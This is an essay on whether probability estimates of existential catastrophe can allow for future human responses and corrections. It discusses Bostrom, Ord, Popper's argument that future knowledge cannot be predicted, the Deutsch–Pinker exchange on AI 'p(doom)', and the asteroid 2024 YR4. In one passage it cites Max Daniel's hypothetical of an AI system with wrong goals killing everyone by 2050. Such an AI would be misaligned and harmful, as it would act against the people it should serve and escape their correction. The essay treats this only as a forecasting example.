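# Whether existential risk estimates can ignore future human problem-solving and correction

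## What a catastrophe probability assumes about human action

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills humanity or permanently and drastically curtails its potential, and an existential risk is the risk of such an event. Over the last few decades, a small group of researchers has tried to estimate the probabilities of these events, partly to help governments and donors decide which dangers to tackle first. These probabilities are hard to estimate because people who see a danger coming usually act on it, and their actions change the probability. Critics influenced by the philosopher Karl Popper argue that the published estimates leave this out and are therefore misleading. Researchers who make the estimates reply that careful estimates already allow for it, and that some disasters would leave nobody able to repair the damage.

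The definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), who in *Existential Risks* classified dangers by how many people they affect and how severely. Existential risks are those that affect everyone and from which humanity could not recover. This excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons, because humanity could eventually recover, but includes a permanent halt to technological development, even if people go on living. According to MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses a different definition in his book *The Precipice*: the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could come through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or an unrecoverable dystopia. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the options and finds extinction a useful concept that does not cover every case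 of interest.

Classifying a disaster as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition therefore involves judging what people would do afterwards. Two historians who agree on how many people a nuclear war would kill could still disagree about whether it would be an existential catastrophe, because they disagree about whether the survivors would rebuild.

### Probabilities without a track record

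The probability of a die roll or a car accident can be estimated by counting how often it has happened in the past. Human extinction has no past cases to count. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes in *Extinction of the human species* that it would take events that have been very improbable historically or have no precedent. The probabilities in this field are therefore mostly credences, which are people's degrees of confidence in a claim, written as numbers between 0 and 1.

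Bostrom explicitly uses "probability" to mean the best subjective estimate available at the time, which depends on who is estimating and what they know. His example is the first atomic bomb test, which some people worried beforehand might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people at the time could not rule the disaster out. In 2002, his own view was that it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%.

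Past data can constrain some of these judgements. For example, the record of smaller asteroid impacts helps researchers estimate how often large ones occur. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published probability claims across 13 kinds of hazard. They describe researchers who extrapolate from smaller disasters or multiply the probabilities of the steps that would lead to a large one. Both methods still require judgement. Two sets of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the chance that laboratory work on influenza would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

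Estimates can vary even more when there is no record to extrapolate from. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal shows a survey in which AI experts estimated the chance of human extinction within five years. Their answers ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

It is also hard to find out who is right. We can check a weather forecaster by seeing whether it rained on about a fifth of the days she gave a 20% chance of rain. A commenter on MichaelA's post observes that Ord's estimates can't be checked this way, because they cover too few events, most of them improbable and far off. Ord asks readers to take his figures only as showing the right order of magnitude, not as wholly objective or precise. MichaelA suspects that even this is too confident for some of the risks. That worry seems fair, but it is no reason to give up on numbers altogether,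 because anyone who funds work on one danger ahead of another has made a similar comparison, whether or not they wrote it down.

### Three estimates of one danger

Some of the disagreement between probability estimates comes from people answering different questions about human response, rather than from evidence about the danger. Human response here means whatever people do, after an estimate is made, to prevent, limit or recover from the danger.

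A no-response estimate is the probability of catastrophe if people do nothing beyond what they already do. It is also called "business as usual", which Beard and colleagues describe as a world where people keep mitigating the risk about as much as they did at the time of the assessment. Existing vaccination programmes, treaties and telescopes continue, but no new effort is added.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome under a stated assumption, such as a given policy. Climate researchers make conditional forecasts when they give separate estimates for different paths of future emissions. Strictly speaking, a no-response estimate is also a conditional forecast, because it assumes that nobody does anything new.

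An all-things-considered estimate is the probability of catastrophe after allowing for every response people may make. It is an average of conditional forecasts, each weighted by the chance of the response it assumes. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the possible responses, and exactly one of them will happen, then:

P(catastrophe) = P(R₁) × P(catastrophe | R₁) + P(R₂) × P(catastrophe | R₂) + …

The upright bar means "given that". Each term multiplies the chance of a response by the risk that would remain if people responded that way. The list of responses has to be complete, so it must include doing nothing new and, though this is harder, responses that nobody has thought of yet.

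An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose some danger carries a 1 in 3 chance of catastrophe if there is no new response, and a 1 in 20 chance if there is a strong one. Suppose also that a strong response has a 59% chance of happening, and that the only alternative is no new response. The overall risk is then 0.59 × 1/20 + 0.41 × 1/3, or 0.0295 + 0.1367, which comes to 0.166, about 1 in 6. Now hold the two conditional forecasts fixed and change only the chance of a strong response:

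| Chance of a strong response | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33% (1 in 3) |
| 30% | 25% (1 in 4) |
| 59% | 17% (1 in 6) |
| 90% | 8% (1 in 13) |
| 100% | 5% (1 in 20) |

Each change of ten percentage points on the left moves the result by nearly three points. Two people who agree about the danger and about how well a strong response would work can still give estimates a factor of three apart (25% against 8%) because one of them thinks such a response is less likely. Estimates of "1 in 3" and "1 in 6" also don't contradict each other if the first assumes no response and the second includes both the chance of a response and its effect.

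Real cases need more than two rows of responses, because a strong effort that begins twenty years before the danger arrives carries different risks from one that begins in the last month.

Publishing the estimate can also change how people respond to the risk. The Substack essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes how a forecast of likely disaster alarms people into preventing it, while a reassuring forecast lets them relax until the danger grows. The essay recommends publishing conditional forecasts. A scientist can then warn that the world is heading for disaster if nobody acts, and separately give the lower probability if people do.

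A commenter on the essay doubts that the trap is a real paradox, and the invented example supports the commenter. Suppose the chance of a strong response is twice the risk the forecaster announces. If she announces 33%, a strong response becomes 67% likely and the true risk falls to about 14%. If she announces 5%, a strong response is only 10% likely and the true risk is about 30%. Announcing either number makes it wrong. But if she announces 21%, the chance of a strong response is about 43% and the true risk is also 21%. The commenter argues that such a self-consistent number always exists when the outcome varies smoothly with the announcement. But to find it, the forecaster would need to know how strongly people react to forecasts.

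### An asteroid that nobody had to deflect

Asteroids make the distinction easy to see because the motion of a rock is so different from human conduct. In early 2025, astronomers were watching 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, far too small to threaten humanity but large enough to take seriously. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN, 2025) reported that the asteroid's chance of striking Earth on 22 December 2032 had peaked at 3.1%.

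Observations never fix an orbit exactly, so astronomers compute many orbits that fit the data. The positions these orbits predict for a given date fill an ellipse, and the impact probability is the share of predictions that hit Earth (Georgia Tech, 2025). As further observations shrink the ellipse, Earth takes up more of the space inside, so the probability can rise even for an asteroid that will miss. The probability collapses once the ellipse no longer includes Earth. For the asteroid 2024 YR4, it had fallen to 0.004%, or about 1 in 26,000, by 23 February 2025. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that James Webb Space Telescope observations in February 2026 ruled out any impact on Earth or the Moon for at least a century.

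The 3.1% from that calculation was a no-response estimate, meaning the chance of impact if nobody deflected the asteroid. Deflection is at least possible. In September 2022 a NASA spacecraft called DART flew into the asteroid Dimorphos and changed its orbit, which NASA (2022) describes as the first time humanity had deliberately altered the motion of a celestial object. If the 3.1% had stood, and there had been an 80% chance of a successful deflection (an invented figure), the overall chance of impact would have been a fifth of 3.1%, or about 0.6%.

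The estimated probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth fell from 3.1% to almost zero without anyone touching the asteroid. Ord distinguishes between two reasons for a lower risk estimate in the case of climate change. People lowered the risk by cutting emissions below what they would otherwise have been. Researchers also found evidence that the temperature would respond less to emissions than they had feared, which meant the risk had been lower all along. With 2024 YR4, the whole fall came from new evidence. Counting it as a success for human response would be a mistake, and people could make the same mistake whenever a feared disaster doesn't happen.

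In most of the dangers that worry risk researchers, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, people create the threat as well as the defence, so no calculation can leave them out as the orbital one does. Even assuming that people do nothing new is a guess about how they will behave, and it is not always a pessimistic one. Beard and colleagues suspect that business-as-usual figures generally overstate future risk because they omit new technology and better government, but they add that economic development can make global systems more fragile, so risk can grow while people carry on as before.

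### What the two sides disagree about

The critics are mostly critical rationalists. Like Popper, they hold that knowledge grows by guessing and then removing errors through criticism, not by accumulating proof or probability. The physicist David Deutsch has applied this idea to humanity's prospects, and he calls any claim about the future "prophecy" if it would require knowledge not yet created. Risk researchers work at institutes devoted to existential and global catastrophic risk or direct their own research towards managing it. Most of them treat probability as a degree of belief and think that a rough probability with stated reasons is better than none.

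Their dispute contains three questions, and people often argue about all of them at once.

Many published estimates come with no statement of whether they allow for human response. Ord says that his overall figure of 1 in 6 for the next hundred years does. Beard and colleagues generally assumed, for the purposes of their review, that all the estimates were business-as-usual ones, without establishing that each estimator had meant this. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that unstated assumptions explain at least some of the gap between forecasts of AI risk, because some people assume heavy investment in safety or strict regulation and others assume neither. If so, forecasters could resolve some of the disagreement by stating their assumptions.

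The 59% in the invented example assumes that someone can estimate how people will respond. Their response depends partly on what they will have discovered by then, and Popper argued that nobody can predict the knowledge that people will create in the future. If that argument applies as broadly as the critics think, no number can be defended in place of the 59%, and the weighted average cannot be computed. Conditional forecasts would be less affected, at least those that assume only responses people already understand.

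Even a very likely response to a danger may come too late, or fail on the one occasion when it has to work. Whether people can rely on response depends largely on correction, which means finding and fixing an error after its effects appear. Critical rationalists put great trust in correction, but Bostrom denies that it is available for existential risks, because an existential catastrophe would leave no one able to learn from it. The scope for correction may differ between dangers. An asteroid seen decades ahead leaves time for a second mission if the first one misses, while a pathogen that spreads for months before anyone falls ill may not leave time for a second attempt.

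## The argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

How people respond to a danger will depend partly on future discoveries. Popper argued that nobody can predict these in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He used "historicism" to mean the belief that social scientists should aim to predict the course of history, and that they can do so by finding its underlying laws or trends. Marxism was the example that mattered most to him. When he was young, he accepted for a time that socialism was scientifically certain to arrive, and it seemed to follow that anyone who resisted it shared the blame for the bloodshed.

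### Five steps

Vaden Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, quotes the argument from Popper's preface. In paraphrase, it runs:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.
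4. Therefore no theory of history can do for historians what theoretical physics does for physicists, and serve as a basis for prediction.
5. Therefore the historicists' main aim is a mistake.

Popper thought that even people who see ideas as mere by-products of material conditions had to accept the first step. If discoveries only partly shape history, the third step shows only that history is partly unpredictable.

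The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper found this step convincing as it stands, writing that if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, whom Masrani also quotes, illustrates it with a conversation in the Old Stone Age. A man predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is, so he describes a rim, spokes and a hub. He then realises that he has just invented the wheel himself, so nobody will invent it in the future.

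The example works because a wheel is a new concept, and stating the prediction requires already having that concept. Many discoveries are less radical. A team that sets out to measure a particle's mass knows what kind of answer it will get and lacks only the figure.

### Why no predictor can foresee its own results

Popper accepted that this reasoning fell short of a logical proof, as the blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* points out. He said he had a proof elsewhere, and he eventually published it in *The Open Universe* in 1982. He concluded that no scientific predictor, whether a human scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. According to Masrani, Popper credited the technique to a personal communication from Alan Turing in about 1950. Turing had earlier shown that no computer program can tell, for every possible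 program, whether that program will ever finish running. Arguments of this kind apply a device to itself to show that there is a case it can't handle.

Suppose a computer starts work at noon on a prediction of everything it will have calculated by one o'clock. Its calculations in that hour include the ones that produce the prediction, so the prediction must describe every step taken to produce it. The computer cannot finish that description before one o'clock, and any answer it reaches after that will describe calculations it has already made.

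Assuming a perfect predictor can also lead to a contradiction. Izolda Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, imagines a super-intelligent predictor in a universe where every event follows from earlier ones. It knows all the laws of nature and has unlimited computing power. It faces a box with a blue bulb and a red bulb, one of which will light at noon. By 11:59 the predictor must press a button if it expects blue, or leave it alone if it expects red. A circuit in the box checks the button and lights the bulb the predictor did not choose. Even if the predictor knows exactly how the circuit works, either answer it gives will be wrong.

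Philosophers disagree about how much this shows. Takács reports that Rummens and Cuypers (2010) traced the contradiction to three conditions combined: the predictor is part of the universe it predicts, its forecast reaches the thing it is forecasting, and that thing then does the opposite. If any of these is missing, the contradiction disappears, so a forecast kept in a sealed envelope could be right. Gijsbers (2023) attributes the contradiction to a more fundamental problem, the impossibility of self-prediction, and connects it to Turing's theorem. Takács sides with Gijsbers, arguing that a predictor whose forecast affects its subject is in effect predicting itself.

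Anyone who publishes a probability of catastrophe is in a similar position, because she belongs to the society whose response she is forecasting, and its members can read her forecast. But some people act on the warning and others ignore it, whereas the circuit reliably does the opposite of what the predictor announces. She can also announce a probability, while the predictor had to choose between two colours, and some probabilities may remain accurate after people have reacted to them.

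The logical result looks sound. In his London Review of Books review of *The Open Universe*, the biologist John Maynard Smith called it reasonable to say that no calculator can predict its own future. Scientific American describes a more general theorem by the physicist David Wolpert, which assumes almost nothing about the laws of physics and applies to any predictor inside the universe it is predicting, however much computing power it has. Wolpert's proof uses an argument similar to the liar's paradox, in which the predictor must answer a yes-or-no question about its own answer.

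These proofs rule out a predictor that is always right, even about itself. Risk researchers don't claim to be infallible, and by giving a probability of 1 in 6, Ord acknowledges that he doesn't know what will happen. A system that cannot predict itself in every case may still do well in most cases, and the theorem doesn't establish how well. So a critic who wants to reject Ord's estimate needs a further argument about probabilities.

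### What Popper left standing

In the same preface, Popper wrote that his argument refutes predictions of historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. He said that economists and other social scientists could still test their theories by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

*Can we predict the future course of history?* relates this to the work of Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of how societies change and tests them against historical data. Turchin uses "prophecy" only for an unconditional statement about what will happen, such as that life on Earth will end in 2012. A prediction made to test a theory differs because its main purpose is to find out whether the theory is wrong.

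The argument still allows conditional forecasts of catastrophe. An epidemiologist can estimate how many people a given virus would kill if governments distributed an existing vaccine within three months. Predicting whether governments would do so is harder, mainly because politics is hard to forecast, but it doesn't require predicting an invention because the vaccine already exists.

Popper's argument most weakens the part of the estimate that covers responses nobody has thought of yet. That part is small for an asteroid due in ten years, because engineers would try to deflect it with methods they already have. It could make up most of an estimate of the risk from biotechnology over a century.

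An article at Mises Wire mentions the objection that Marx described tendencies and never claimed they were inevitable, in which case Popper refuted something Marx didn't hold. The article sets this objection aside to examine Popper's argument itself. Risk researchers have a stronger case for making the same objection than Marxists do, because they attach probabilities to their claims.

### Deutsch on prediction and prophecy

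Deutsch does not think that probability can get around the unpredictability of future knowledge. He explained why to the podcast host Joe Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, using an example from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Someone in 1900 forecasting how people would produce energy over the next century would have left out nuclear energy, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and nobody knew that it could be a source of power.

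If the forecaster had somehow known that nuclear power was coming by the middle of the century, he might have concluded that people would soon burn much less coal and oil, so carbon dioxide would not build up and cause global warming. He would have been wrong again, because he could not have known that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear power. This second mistake is more instructive for estimating human response, because he would have been right about the technology but missed a change in political and moral ideas. Deutsch counts such ideas as knowledge too, even when they are mistaken.

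For Deutsch, a claim about the future is a prediction rather than a prophecy if it follows from a good explanation. (Popper drew a similar contrast early on, and the Online Archive of California lists his 1948 speech on "Prediction and Prophecy".) A good explanation, in Deutsch's sense, is hard to alter while still accounting for what it is supposed to explain, and its rivals have failed under criticism. Even predicting the orbit of Mars requires assuming that nobody moves the planet. Our explanation for why that assumption is safe for now is that moving Mars would take an extreme change in what humans can do.

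Deutsch applies the same standard to probabilities. He thinks they make sense where we understand the physical process behind the outcomes, as with cards or dice. He accepts that astronomers can calculate the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit Earth in the next thousand years. But he says there is no way to estimate that chance for objects from the Oort cloud, a distant shell of icy bodies around the solar system. When Walker asked whether figures like Ord's 1 in 6 should help decide which risks to address, Deutsch answered "absolutely not". He still thought much of Ord's book was well argued, though he admitted that he hadn't read all of it.

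The argument seems too strict about the Oort cloud. Craters record impacts from every source, so they put some limit on the total impact rate, including the part that comes from distant comets. That limit does depend on an explanation, namely that nothing suggests the supply of comets is about to jump. Deutsch might accept the figure on those terms, but then a rough number can be legitimate without a full model of the process behind it.

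Deutsch also told Walker that he admired a book from the 1970s which argued that the Soviet Union would last until about 1984 and then collapse. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, but Deutsch counts the book as a success because its author explained why the Soviet system could not survive. Yet new ideas influenced the Soviet collapse about as much as they influence any event. If a good explanation can support a roughly dated forecast of that collapse, we can't reject other forecasts about human affairs merely because future ideas will affect them. We have to judge the explanation behind each forecast. For some catastrophe estimates, that explanation may be very weak. The AI experts in titotal's survey are very unlikely to have shared an explanation, because their answers differed so widely.

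### Numbers for AI doom

In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Walker asked Deutsch, a physicist, and Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, about "p(doom)", slang for a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction. Pinker called the best-known doom scenarios preposterous, and Deutsch thought the fear was a passing fashion, but they disagreed about whether it makes sense to put a number on the risk.

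Deutsch said that our expectations do vary in strength, but that turning them into numbers adds nothing, just as asking someone whether she is very sure adds nothing to asking whether she is sure. He also thought that asking her for the probability that civilisation will end was a trap. If she answers 0 or 1, she breaks the rules of the probability theory she is supposed to be using, because no evidence could change her mind. If she gives any other number, even one in a million, her questioner will say that it is far too high, that the loss would be infinite, and that she must do whatever he says to prevent it. Deutsch said that her number would describe only her state of mind, and that the real probability of the event is "unknowable" because vast numbers of unknown forces will act on it.

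The trap depends on treating the loss as infinite. If the loss is the eight billion people now alive, a one in a million chance means 8,000 expected deaths, which is serious but comparable to other problems that governments spend money on, while a one in ten chance means 800 million. These estimates would justify very different policies, so it matters which is closer to the truth.

Deutsch's worry applies more strongly to people who add up all the lives that might ever exist. The essay *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress* points out that Bostrom has suggested there could be 10⁶⁴ sentient beings in the future. Even a credence of 10⁻¹⁹ per cent that some project would save them gives 10⁴³ lives saved in expectation. With numbers this large, the credence hardly matters, and lowering it doesn't defeat the argument. This is a good reason to distrust the multiplication, but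 a weaker reason to distrust an estimate such as 1 in 6, which doesn't depend on the number of future people.

Pinker answered that people already use numbers for one-off events, and profit from it. He had been following a market in which traders bet on whether the president of Harvard would have to resign by the end of the year, and the price moved with events that made her resignation more or less likely. Over many such bets, people whose credences match the world will make money and others will lose it. Pinker also cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research found that newspaper pundits do worse than people who put numbers on their forecasts and adjust them as information comes in. Someone forecasting a terrorist attack, for example, might begin with the number of attacks in the past five years. Pinker thinks this habit helps correct people's thinking, because they otherwise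 often judge how likely an event is by how vividly they can imagine it.

Deutsch replied that these markets reward knowledge. He had once bought shares in Apple when everyone expected the company to fail, because he thought he knew something they didn't, and his feelings about the bet were irrelevant. He doubted that betting helps anyone think more clearly, given how people behave at roulette and horse races. On Tetlock's forecasters, he said he would sooner bet on explanatory knowledge than on extrapolated trends. Pinker objected that in Tetlock's research people with big ideas did far worse than those who simply collected as much data as they could. Deutsch answered that beating newspaper columnists proves little, because people with deep explanations don't write newspaper columns.

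Deutsch and Pinker disagree less than they seem to. Deutsch says a market price, which is a number, reflects what the traders know, so his objection is to numbers that aren't based on knowledge. Pinker had allowed before the argument began that people in "spectacular ignorance" may just be picking numbers at random.

The forecasting records that Pinker relies on are also of limited use for long-range questions. Masrani quotes Tetlock as saying there is no evidence that anyone can forecast geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the very obvious and the occasional lucky hit. The records therefore support estimating the probability that a government will fund vaccine research next year, but they provide little basis for estimating whether humanity will have a defence against some new weapon in 2090.

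### Laws and trends

Masrani uses Popper's argument against longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future is among the most important things anyone can do now. He thinks longtermists are a new kind of historicist. In his account, they treat technological progress as guaranteed by a law and let a future they claim to foresee take priority over present suffering.

Max Daniel, then a scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had objected to an earlier essay in which Masrani used Popper this way. Daniel wrote that Popper allows conditional predictions, and asked why longtermists can't make do with those. He also argued that the harm warming does by 2100 depends on social, economic and technological developments, which are textbook examples of what Popper says we can't predict, yet nobody concludes that governments should do nothing about the climate.

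Daniel thought dangerous AI was harder to predict than the climate, but only by degree. Climate researchers can say what will happen if present trends continue, and AI researchers can similarly say when a computer as powerful as a brain would become affordable if the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling regularly, as Moore's law describes. He added that we can't consider only the well-understood part of the future, because knowing the temperature in 2100 is of little use if an AI system with the wrong goals kills everyone in 2050.

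Masrani answers that climate science differs in kind from AI forecasting because it rests on laws, while AI forecasts rest only on trends. Laws hold everywhere and always, so astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 and that two of Uranus's moons will collide in about a million years. Climate researchers similarly know how greenhouse gases trap heat and how much more water vapour warm air can hold. Trends don't continue indefinitely. A child who grows a foot in her first year and two feet in her second will not be fifty feet tall at fifty. Moore's law, despite its name, is also a trend. Masrani blames the failed forecasts of mass famine and exhausted resources on mistaking trends for laws, and he asks what laws longtermists can base their forecasts on, as climate scientists do with the greenhouse effect.

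This distinction is real, and it is a reason to doubt forecasts that extend a trend for centuries. Masrani's best example is a table by Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, in which the number of future lives ranges from 10¹⁴ to 10⁴⁵, depending on how long humanity lasts and whether it spreads through the galaxy as digital minds.

This answer to Daniel is incomplete, though. We can use physics to predict how much warming a given quantity of emissions will cause, but not how much people will emit or whether they will have invented cheap batteries. Masrani in effect concedes this in an appendix, where he says that the firmest findings of climate science are modest ones backed by physical law, and dismisses long-range climate forecasts as largely unsuccessful. Daniel's point was that governments choose climate policies anyway, using a reliable conditional forecast and a guess about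 society.

Some existential risks allow the same combination. In 2090, an infection will still spread if each patient passes it on to more than one other person on average. Soot from burning cities blocks sunlight whatever the politics of the war that caused the fires. Estimates of the dangers of advanced AI have less of this kind of support, so Masrani's question is hard for the people who make them to answer.

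The distinction between laws and trends also doesn't match the distinction between what we can and can't predict. Maynard Smith's review cites a mathematical result, which Popper himself used, showing that even where strict laws hold, a tiny difference in starting conditions can grow into an enormous difference in the outcome. Masrani, meanwhile, accepts that people may extrapolate trends, so long as they don't do it "arbitrarily far" into the future, which seems to make the limit a matter of degree. *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, which builds on Masrani's earlier essay, gives what is probably the most defensible version of the critics' case. It grants that estimating the effect of a malaria charity and estimating AI risk differ in degree, but argues that each further degree makes the numbers more arbitrary and should make us more sceptical.

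### Forecasting a solution without knowing what it is

People often predict a result without knowing how it will come about. MacIntyre's caveman could not predict the wheel, but he could have bet that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads within his lifetime. A novelist who hasn't worked out her plot can still be fairly confident of finishing the book. A drug company can use the results of earlier candidate medicines to estimate how many of its current ones will work, even though it doesn't know which.

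Being unable to describe a discovery does not rule out estimating whether someone will make it. Popper's proof concerns what the future knowledge will be. The all-things-considered estimate requires only the chance that people will have found an adequate answer by a certain date and will use it.

The harder question is how to estimate that chance. The drug company has a long record of similar attempts. Somebody estimating whether people will learn to control a machine cleverer than themselves has no such record, and has to decide which past problems this one resembles. She will be more hopeful if she compares it with aircraft safety than if she compares it with preventing war. People may also find a solution and then refuse it, as Deutsch's forecaster of 1900 shows. None of this makes an estimate contradictory, but it can make the range of defensible answers so wide that the middle of it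 carries little information.

### Choosing without a number

People who refuse to estimate a risk still have to decide what to do about it. Suppose a defence costs $1 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage if the danger arrived. On expected cost alone, it is worth buying if the chance of the danger is above 1 in 1,000. A minister who buys it acts as if the chance were higher, and one who turns it down acts as if it were lower, even if neither would name a figure.

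In the comments on *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, one reader complains that people say they know too little to give numbers and then trust their unstated intuitions to guide them well. He grants that it's easy to lie with numbers but says it's even easier without them. The author replies that probabilities for unknowable events give a false sense of security. On this view, people who admit their ignorance will stop looking for the best decision, expect every decision to have bad side effects, and concentrate on being able to correct them.

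The arithmetic overstates what we can infer from the minister's choice. She may have bought the defence for other reasons, such as creating jobs, and at most her choice shows whether she thinks the probability is above or below 1 in 1,000. Deutsch would say that she should act on the best available explanation. A person stays off the motorway because she thinks the next car would kill her, and she doesn't need a probability to decide that.

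This approach works when one explanation has beaten its rivals, but it gives less help to someone with a limited budget and several plausible dangers. Deutsch told Walker that we are not doing enough about artificially caused pandemics and that we should develop defences against asteroids faster. He gave good reasons and no numbers, but "not enough" is a judgement about how large a danger is compared with the cost of reducing it, which is what a risk estimate is meant to express. Popper's own emphasis on criticism also gives some support to estimates, because other people can challenge a forecaster's 59% chance of a strong response much more easily than a feeling that people will probably cope.

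### Whether optimists may forecast

If the probability of catastrophe is unknowable, then nobody is entitled to say that 1 in 6 is too high. Deutsch accepts a version of this. Walker reminded him of a passage in *The Beginning of Infinity* about humans achieving immortality within the next few lifetimes, and asked whether it was a prophecy. Deutsch couldn't remember the wording, but replied that if he had said people would solve the problem within a given number of years, that was prophecy and he shouldn't have written it. He would defend a more limited claim, that nothing in present biology requires a fixed limit to the human lifespan.

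Other statements by the critics are harder to reconcile with the rule. Masrani gives "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a nonsensical prediction. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. If nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, the claim that we won't have AGI in the next 50 years is nonsense too. In the conversation with Pinker, Deutsch said he thought AGI was still a very long way off, since he saw no sign of it. He presented this as a guess, but it is still a guess about when people will make a discovery, and he used it as a reason to think that researchers can't usefully work on AGI safety yet.

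Deutsch argues that gloomy forecasts deserve more suspicion than hopeful ones because attempts at prophecy lean towards bad outcomes. A forecaster can often see a problem coming, but she leaves out the solution because nobody has thought of it yet. This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes no response to a problem and presents the resulting estimate as a forecast of what will happen. But unforeseen knowledge also brings unforeseen dangers. A forecaster in 1900 who didn't foresee nuclear power wouldn't have foreseen nuclear weapons either. If forecasts do lean towards pessimism, a careful forecaster can correct for it by lowering her estimate, which she couldn't do if the probability were completely unknowable.

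Deutsch's general optimism avoids the problem because it is a claim about what is possible. He holds that people can solve any problem that the laws of nature allow them to solve, provided they have the right knowledge. His claim sets no date for when they will have that knowledge, and timing matters a great deal for an existential risk.

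## The argument for trusting later correction

Deutsch gives the most general reason for trusting people to correct their mistakes. In *The Principle of Optimism*, an excerpt from *The Beginning of Infinity*, he holds that all evils, including disease and ageing, come from insufficient knowledge. He thinks that when people try to improve something and fail, it is always because they didn't know enough in time.

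Deutsch bases this on physics. A sick person is a physical object, and curing her means turning that object into the same person in good health. No law of nature rules this out, so the only obstacle is not knowing how. Eliason, in his notes on the book, quotes the general version: for any physical change, and any given amount of time and resources, either the laws of nature forbid the change or people could achieve it with the right knowledge. Deutsch sees no third possibility, because if some change stayed out of reach however much people knew, that would be a regularity in nature, and whatever explained it would be a law of nature.

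The Substack essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* raises the worry that Deutsch's claim is a tautology, since it seems to mean only that we can solve a problem once we know how. But the claim has substance because Deutsch denies both that human reason has a limit beyond which it can't make improvements and that some truths will always be beyond our understanding.

Pinker summarised his view for Walker by saying that problems are inevitable, problems are solvable, and solutions create new problems that people must solve in turn. For example, antibiotics cured infections that used to kill people, and then resistant bacteria evolved. Deutsch told the science journalist John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that he opposes utopianism because progress comes only through piecemeal, tentative improvements. A society that makes progress this way will keep making mistakes,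 so its safety depends on finding and fixing them.

### Acting before the solution exists

Deutsch illustrates his optimism with an old story. A man sentenced to death wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's favourite horse to talk. He explains to another prisoner that a lot can happen in a year. The king might die, the horse might die, he might die himself, or the horse might talk. Deutsch adds other ways out, such as a conjuring trick that makes the horse seem to talk, or a different task that would please the king more. Each may be unlikely, but the prisoner needs only one. If he had ten independent ways out, each with a 10% chance of working, he would have a 65% chance that at least one worked.

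The prisoner can't do that calculation, because the way out may be an idea he hasn't had yet. Deutsch sensibly concludes that the prisoner must not plan as if the idea will never come, but it would be equally unwise to plan as if it will. The prisoner also had nothing to lose from the bargain, since the king had already condemned him. A free man who staked his life on teaching a horse to talk would be making a terrible bet, even though he could have the same ideas. So the story fits a danger that people already face, such as an approaching asteroid, better than a danger they are deciding whether to create.

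Deutsch also distinguishes between hard problems and problems that people are unlikely to solve. Mathematicians solve hard problems all the time, and may leave an easy one unsolved because nobody finds it interesting. So someone can agree that saving civilisation will be difficult without thinking that people will probably fail. His example is the Moon landing. President Kennedy said in 1962 that the rocket would need metal alloys, some of which nobody had invented yet. Deutsch thinks nobody could have estimated the chance of success until far into the project, because it depended on undiscovered solutions to problems that engineers hadn't yet met. Rational people still expected it to succeed, because they understood what kind of problem it was.

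The Moon programme is also an example of correction. In January 1967, a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts. Engineers redesigned the spacecraft's cabin and hatch, and two astronauts walked on the Moon in July 1969. The fire was a dreadful mistake, but the engineers were still alive and able to learn from it.

### Why forecasts might be too gloomy

Deutsch believes that people who try to foresee the unforeseeable tend towards pessimism. His example in *The Beginning of Infinity* is the physicist Albert Michelson's 1894 speech at the opening of a laboratory in Chicago. Michelson said that physicists had already discovered all the more important fundamental laws, and that the chance of new discoveries replacing them was "exceedingly remote". He expected future discoveries to come "in the sixth place of decimals", meaning from more precise measurements of things already known.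 Einstein published his special theory of relativity eleven years later, and quantum theory soon overturned much of the rest.

Michelson was using the best knowledge available, but he could not use the physics of 1894 to predict what would replace it. Deutsch points out that Michelson had never conceived of the expansion of the universe, let alone judged it improbable. Similarly, someone estimating a risk can list every response she can think of and give each a reasonable probability, yet the response that people eventually use may not be on the list.

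Michelson was wrong about how much physicists would learn, but he wasn't predicting a disaster. To infer a bias towards predicting disaster from his mistake, Deutsch needs to show that problems are easier to see in advance than their solutions. He gives a good example from arguments about overpopulation. We can calculate the food and housing that an extra billion people would need at today's standard of living, but not what those people would discover or how far their discoveries would help to feed and house everyone. A forecaster who includes only what she can calculate will therefore include the extra needs but omit any discoveries that would help to meet them.

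One objection is that Deutsch seems to claim the knowledge of the future that he says nobody has, because to call forecasts too pessimistic, he must have some idea of how things will turn out.

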